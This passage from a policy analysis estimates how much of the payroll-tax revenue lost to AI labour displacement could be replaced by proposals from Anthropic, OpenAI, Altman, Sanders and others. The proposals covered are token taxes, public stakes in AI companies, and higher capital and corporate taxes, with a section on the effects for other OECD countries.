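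Finally, a token tax that only American providers pay could lead customers to switch to foreign ones. Casar answers that he is not interested in a "race to the bottom" with China, but this does not stop anyone from switching. A better answer is to tax sales based on where the customer is, as countries with value-added taxes do for foreign digital services. Americans would then owe the same tax on a Chinese model as on Claude, as long as the foreign seller complied.

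A compute tax is harder to protect in this way because the hardware can be in another country. The Tax Foundation warns that bills to remove tax breaks for data centres could send them overseas, and Cato's Scott Lincicome gives the same warning about efforts to block them. But Lincicome also expects American demand to get data centres built without subsidies, which suggests that modest extra costs would not drive them all away.

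### The labs' programmes in 2025

In June 2025, while Amodei was suggesting taxes in interviews, Anthropic started its Economic Futures Program. It offered grants of up to $50,000 for studies of AI's economic effects, along with conferences in Washington and London and more data on how people use Claude. Anthropic asked for policy proposals in the announcement but did not mention tax. That autumn the company committed $10 million to expand the programme.

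Tax proposals appeared in October, when Anthropic published nine ideas, mostly from outside researchers and its own advisers. Five would change the tax system: better tax treatment of spending on staff training, an end to some corporate loopholes, token or compute taxes, a value-added tax, and a low-rate tax on business wealth. The last, from the tax scholar David Gamage, resembles the tax on companies in Altman's American Equity Fund, but Gamage would use it alongside income tax because few companies could avoid both.

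Anthropic did not endorse the list. It said that token and compute taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. The only idea it said it had consistently supported was faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would help it grow.

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 focused mainly on attracting investment in chips, data centres and energy to the United States and did not propose a tax on AI companies. The company's economic research that year, including a large study of how people use ChatGPT, did not cover tax either. OpenAI turned to tax in its April 2026 paper.

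### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic published its framework alongside Amodei's June essay. Anthropic matches policies to three levels of unemployment, and new taxes appear only at the highest.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | New taxes |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers that retain staff | None |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who exhaust them, rules to slow the pace of displacement | None |
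| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly including basic income or a public fund | Candidates only: capital gains, consumption, the digital sector, or AI use measured by tokens, compute or revenue |

The capital accounts would build on the Trump Accounts for children. Anthropic wants to extend them first to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. It does not say who would give up those shares. It proposes the accounts for the mildest scenario because investments need time to grow, and admits that they would not cushion job losses in the near term. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 after ten years, which would do little to replace a lost salary.

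New taxes also take time, because Congress has to pass them and the tax authorities have to write rules and build collection systems. Anthropic asks for better unemployment-benefit systems before a crisis and mentions revenue collection in the same passage, but it does not propose passing a tax now that could take effect later. Casar would set up the tax now at a low rate, and says he would rather prepare even if the crisis never comes.

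The threshold for the highest level is also vague, since Anthropic had not put a number on "unprecedented" (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment was 4.3% when the framework appeared. The official monthly rate reached nearly 15% in April 2020, and economists estimate that about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933. If the Great Depression is the benchmark, even the 20% unemployment that Amodei warned of in 2025 would fall short of it.

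Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share". So far it has pledged $350 million, or about a dollar per American. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* allocates $200 million of this to research and trials of economic policies and $150 million to a national fellowship for people early in their careers.

Using unemployment as the main trigger is also a problem because revenue from wage taxes can fall while almost everyone has a job. If AI takes over an $80,000 job and the worker soon finds another at $50,000, unemployment is unchanged, but the annual payroll tax on their wages falls from $12,240 to $7,650, and their income tax falls too. The official unemployment rate also excludes people who leave the workforce. Wage insurance, which Anthropic proposes for the mildest scenario, would replace part of the worker's lost $30,000, adding to government spending just as revenue fell.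 Anthropic cites American evidence that such insurance pays for itself by getting people back to work sooner, but describes the results from Canada and Germany as less encouraging.

Anthropic recognises that jobs can survive while pay gets worse, and tells governments to watch wages, underemployment, workforce participation and the labour share as well as unemployment. But it sets no thresholds for these other measures at which policy should change. The labour share has already fallen to its lowest since 1929, while unemployment in June was still below the first of Anthropic's thresholds. Casar's bill has a milder form of the same weakness. Its tax rates would stay at their minimum if AI cut pay without causing unemployment, though its revenue would still rise with AI sales.

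## How much wage-tax revenue the proposals could replace

If taxable wages fell by a tenth, which is roughly five points of labour share in today's economy, payroll tax revenue would also fall by a tenth, or about $181 billion a year at fiscal 2026 levels. The federal government would also lose income tax on those wages and gain some tax on the extra profits, so the table uses $181 billion only as a benchmark for the proposals.

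| Proposal | Yearly yield | Share of the $181 billion | Who would get the money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% token tax on Anthropic's current sales | $2 billion | 1% | People who lose work | Own calculation |
| 5% of OpenAI | $1.7 billion | 1% | Citizens | Own calculation |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $28 billion | 15% | Citizens | Own calculation |
| Sanders's 50% stake | $280 billion | 155% | Citizens | Own calculation from his office's $7 trillion valuation |
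| American Equity Fund after ten years | $3.4 trillion | 19 times | Citizens | Altman's 2021 assumptions |
| American Equity Fund at recent values, with prices down a third | $1.3 trillion | 7 times | Citizens | Own calculation |
| Corporation tax at 31% instead of 21% | $181 billion | 100% | Federal budget | Own calculation |
| Double the effective tax rate on capital gains | $90 billion per $1 trillion of gains | 50% | Federal budget | Own calculation |
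| 1% tax on all consumer spending | $220 billion | 121% | Federal budget | Own calculation |

The rows for stakes assume a return of 4% a year. Using the 5% payout behind the earlier per-person figures would raise the amounts in those rows by a quarter. The table omits OpenAI's public wealth fund because the company didn't say how large it would be. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify tax rates, so the rates in the last two rows are illustrative.

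### Taxes on sales and stakes in companies

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a November 2026 securities filing, which is $68 billion a year at that rate. Amodei's proposed 3% tax would raise about $2 billion from that. If OpenAI had the same revenue, the two companies would owe about $4 billion, enough to replace eight days of the lost payroll tax.

For a 3% tax to cover the whole loss, taxable AI sales would have to reach $6 trillion a year, which is 89 times Anthropic's current sales rate and about 18% of the American economy. Some forecasts go that high. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes work by Jessica Wachter, of the Wharton business school, and Jonathan Wachter, who infer future growth from what technology firms are spending on data centres. In their scenarios, the AI sector grows to 8% to 39% of the economy. If all of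 that were taxable sales, a 3% tax would raise $79 billion to $386 billion in an economy of today's size. It would raise less in practice because in-house use would not be taxed.

If AI sales were $1 trillion, the tax would have to be 18%, and the objections about slower adoption and untaxed foreign sellers would carry much more weight than they do at 3%. Casar's bill would initially raise about as much as Amodei's idea, but $14.21 of every $100 that employers spent on the jobs it funds would return to the social insurance funds as payroll tax.

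If the government sold a 5% stake in OpenAI all at once, it would raise $43 billion, enough to cover about 12 weeks of lost wage-tax revenue. Only Sanders's proposed 50% stake is large enough to cover the loss every year, but his bill commits the income to the public.

The American Equity Fund is far larger than any of these. On Altman's assumptions it would raise almost twice what all payroll taxes bring in now, but only after asset values had doubled. It would raise less at recent values. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggest that 2% of the stock listed on US exchanges would be worth a trillion dollars, which implies a total of about $50 trillion, the same as Altman's figure for 2021. This round number is probably too low, since share prices have risen a good deal in five years. With shares at $50 trillion, land at Altman's $30 trillion, and all prices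 down by a third, the tax would raise $1.3 trillion. Each further $10 trillion of share value would add about $170 billion.

The budget would gain nothing directly, because the fund would pay everything to citizens. Altman also expected the country to "reduce a lot of other taxes" once it taxed companies and land, which would leave the budget with less. Congress could count the payments as taxable income. If people owed an average of 12% on them, the Treasury would collect $160 billion, a little less than the yardstick. Congress could instead cut spending. Altman expected people to use some of the money for their education and healthcare, though he proposed no cuts to either budget.

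Land matters more here than its share of the total suggests because landowners would pay in cash, about $500 billion, which is nearly three times the yardstick. Companies would pay in shares, which Social Security would have to sell before it could pay pensions.

### Higher taxes on gains and profits

The revenue from a capital gains tax depends on when people sell their assets. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, make a rough allowance for this. They divide the 25.9% average tax rate of the richest fifth of households by three, to get an effective rate of about 9%, because owners put off selling and heirs owe no tax on gains from before they inherited.

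Doubling that rate would raise $181 billion only if taxable gains came to $2 trillion a year and investors did not sell less in response, though they surely would. If Congress instead taxed gains as they arose, at the full 25.9%, gains of $1.1 trillion would raise the same amount. Taxing gains this way would raise nearly twice as much as doubling the rate would from the same gains.

The 9% may be too low. Dynan and colleagues also cite the tax scholar Zachary Liscow, who argues that existing taxes apply to about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%, counting unsold gains as income. Liscow would raise ordinary tax rates and end the exemption for unsold gains at death, which would avoid having to value everyone's assets each year.

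Higher taxes on capital don't always leave money for social insurance. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wants to tax capital gains like wages but would use the proceeds to abolish federal income tax for people earning under $100,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*).

Corporation tax looks more promising than Altman acknowledged in his 2021 essay. It brought in $381 billion in fiscal 2026, so raising the rate to about 31% would bring in another $181 billion if profits stayed the same. The rate was 35% until 2017. Companies would respond by moving some profits abroad and investing less, so the rate would have to be higher than 31% to raise the full amount. OpenAI suggested raising more from corporate income but, as Lichtenberg points out, avoided naming a rate.

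There are two reasons for caution about relying on corporate tax. First, in their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI companies that reinvest most of their surplus and so show little taxable profit. Second, the AI boom has not yet raised corporate tax receipts. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) shows that they fell in the first eight months of the fiscal year, while payroll and individual income tax receipts rose. Faster write-offs for new equipment probably explain part of the fall.

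### Whether growth would create the tax base

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". A simple calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose the government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income:

revenue = total income × (0.30 × labour share + 0.15 × capital share)

The table starts with an income of $100 and a labour share of 60%, then cuts the labour share to 40%.

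| | Before | Labour share 40%, no growth | Labour share 40%, 14% growth | Labour share 40%, 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100 | $100 | $114 | $150 |
| Wages | $60 | $40 | $46 | $60 |
| Total revenue | $24 | $21 | $24 | $31.50 |

Growth of 14% restores total revenue, so Amodei's claim is plausible on this measure. But wages and payroll tax revenue are still 24% lower. The social insurance funds need growth of 50% to recover their lost revenue, unless Congress gives them money from other taxes.

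In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI makes productivity grow one percentage point a year faster than officially forecast. The economy is then 9% larger after 10 years than it would otherwise have been, 21% larger after 20 and 35% larger after 30. At that pace, the extra growth would restore total revenue after about 15 years but would not restore wages within 30.

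The outcome is much better if wages stay at $60 while the economy grows by 35% and owners of capital take all the extra income. The labour share still drops, to 44%, but revenue rises by 22% and the social insurance funds lose nothing.

The effect on revenue also depends on how quickly the labour share falls. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, modelled how far the share would have to drop before tax revenue fell. It considers such a drop highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to find other jobs. The formula above supports part of this argument. If the economy grows by 3% in a year, the labour share has to fall from 60% to about 55% within that year before total revenue shrinks. A more gradual decline would only slow revenue growth. But payroll tax revenue shrinks as soon as total taxable pay does.

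Growth also helps the budget because some spending doesn't keep up with the economy. Dynan and colleagues estimate that half a percentage point of extra productivity growth, shared evenly between workers and owners, would leave federal debt lower by 39% of GDP after thirty years. Only 2 of those points come from revenue growing faster than the economy, while 30 come from spending growing more slowly than it. Social Security, for example, links a new retiree's pension to wages but then raises it only with prices. The economists doubt that Congress would let pensioners and public services fall so far behind, and call the improvement at least partly illusory.

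### Published estimates

The most direct near-term estimate comes from the Budget Lab at Yale. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) find that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), this scenario assumes that GDP grows by 3.3% a year while the labour share falls. With slow AI growth, revenue would hardly change.

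Iselin and Nunn also estimate that the revenue gain would be about twice as large if the labour share stayed at its 2026 level. Revenue would still rise in their scenario, but the shift towards capital would reduce the gain by around $216 billion a year, slightly more than a tenth of payroll taxes. For comparison, the expected deficit is $2.2 trillion. If AI widens the gap between high and low salaries, more pay would fall into the higher income-tax bands, which would help offset the loss from the shift towards capital.

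Dynan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion over thirty years. In their most disruptive scenario, unemployment is 2 points higher, 4% of the adult population has left the workforce, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. They estimate that the government would collect about 15% of that income. On current forecasts, debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175%. In this scenario it would end up 49 percentage points of GDP lower than forecast, which is still above today's level. If the same households received the money as a mixture of pay and profit, debt would be 94 points lower than forecast, which is below today's level. The estimate leaves out the tax lost when existing wages turn into profit, so in that respect it is generous.

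*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a paper from the policy research institute RAND, is more pessimistic. It simulates AI replacing either 10% of the workforce or all of it, and varies whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. Even if workers moved to jobs with similar pay, the damage to the budget would resemble that of a recession. If monopolists kept most of the saved wages as profit, the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double for each dollar of that new profit to yield as much tax as a dollar of wages. This is higher than the 31% in the earlier calculation because that figure also counts the extra tax collected on profits companies already make.

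The labs' proposals would raise less revenue if competition forced AI companies to sell at cost, even though workers might still lose their jobs. Customers would gain from lower prices, but the companies would have little profit to tax, their shares would be worth less, and a percentage tax on AI sales would bring in less.

Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. They would move first to consumption taxes, which reach the owners of AI companies when they spend. A steady 25% tax on purchases, for example, has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. The American consumption tax base is roughly $22 trillion, so a tax of less than 1% would raise the yardstick amount, though exempting food or rent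 would push the rate up.

Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model gives a yearly tax on AI capital of about 4% for an economy in which AI systems themselves use most resources. Altman proposed a rate of 2.5%.

These estimates mostly leave out new spending on people who lose work. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree", partly because of what the government might have to spend in response. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a $15,000 universal basic income would cost more than $5 trillion a year. Altman's fund would not cover that even on his own assumptions, and Amodei's token tax would need sales of $167 trillion to raise that much.

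### Revenue that rises and falls with share prices

Payroll tax revenue is steadier than share prices. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost more than half its value between its 2007 peak and its 2009 low, while federal payroll tax receipts fell by about 4% between fiscal 2008 and 2010. If a government had relied on Altman's fund, the part of its revenue that came from companies would have halved in the same recession, when more people needed help.

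Revenue from shares offers some protection against AI reducing wage-tax revenue. If AI replaces many workers and makes companies richer, share prices rise as wage-tax revenue falls. Shares fall if AI disappoints, but people keep their jobs and go on paying payroll tax. Korinek and Lockwood favour public stakes partly as such insurance. The protection fails if AI replaces workers but is sold too cheaply to enrich its makers. Altman's fund would offer better protection in that case than a stake in OpenAI, because it would also own shares in the companies that buy AI.

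Dynan and colleagues give two more advantages of ownership. A later Congress would find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate, and if a company avoided tax to enrich its shareholders, the public would share in the gain. But they warn against treating expected returns as certain. If Congress committed the $280 billion a year from Sanders's fund to Social Security and AI shares then lost half their value, it would have to find $140 billion elsewhere or sell shares at depressed prices.

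### Countries without large AI companies

Governments outside the United States could lose wage taxes without collecting tax on AI companies' profits. The average country in the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy economies, takes 34.9% of the cost of employing someone and 20.2% of company profits, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. If a firm in such a country replaced $100 of labour with an American AI service, the government would lose about $34.90 in wage taxes and might collect nothing on the AI company's profits. These figures leave out taxes on dividends.

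| | AI costs $20 | AI costs $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on labour | $34.90 | $34.90 |
| Tax on the firm's extra profit | $16.16 | $2.02 |
| Net loss | $18.74 | $32.88 |
| Yield of a 3% token tax | $0.60 | $2.70 |

Expensive AI is worse for this country, because most of what employers save on wages leaves the country as payments to the American supplier. In the United States, high prices would at least create profits that the government could tax.

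Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, simulate six scenarios for an average OECD country. Total revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best scenario and 15% lower in the worst. After subtracting support for displaced workers, the worst outcome is a 28% decline. Ieong and colleagues stress that these are not predictions and that countries will differ. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *AI meets trade*, expect AI to add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person across the OECD and G20. With the illustrative 30% and 15% tax rates, that growth would take about 13 years to make up the revenue lost from a two-point drop in the labour share at the bottom of the range, and little more than one year at the top.

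Existing rules give these countries only a weak claim on AI profits. Google pays over 80% of its corporation tax in the United States but earns less than half its revenue there. An international plan would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are, but American objections have stalled it. Even if it took effect, it would raise little. For an AI company with $100 billion in sales and $30 billion in profit, the plan would share out a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin, or $5 billion. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $500 million of that, and would collect about $100 million at the average corporation tax rate.

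A 3% token tax on the same customers would raise $300 million. *Token Taxes*, a paper on the economic risks of very advanced AI, favours the tax because it raises money where people use AI, wherever the model is hosted. Any country could adopt one without waiting for a treaty, although the US government might retaliate. Copying the plans for public stakes would be harder. A government without a domestic equivalent of OpenAI could still buy shares in OpenAI itself, but it would have to pay the market price from a budget already losing wage-tax revenue.
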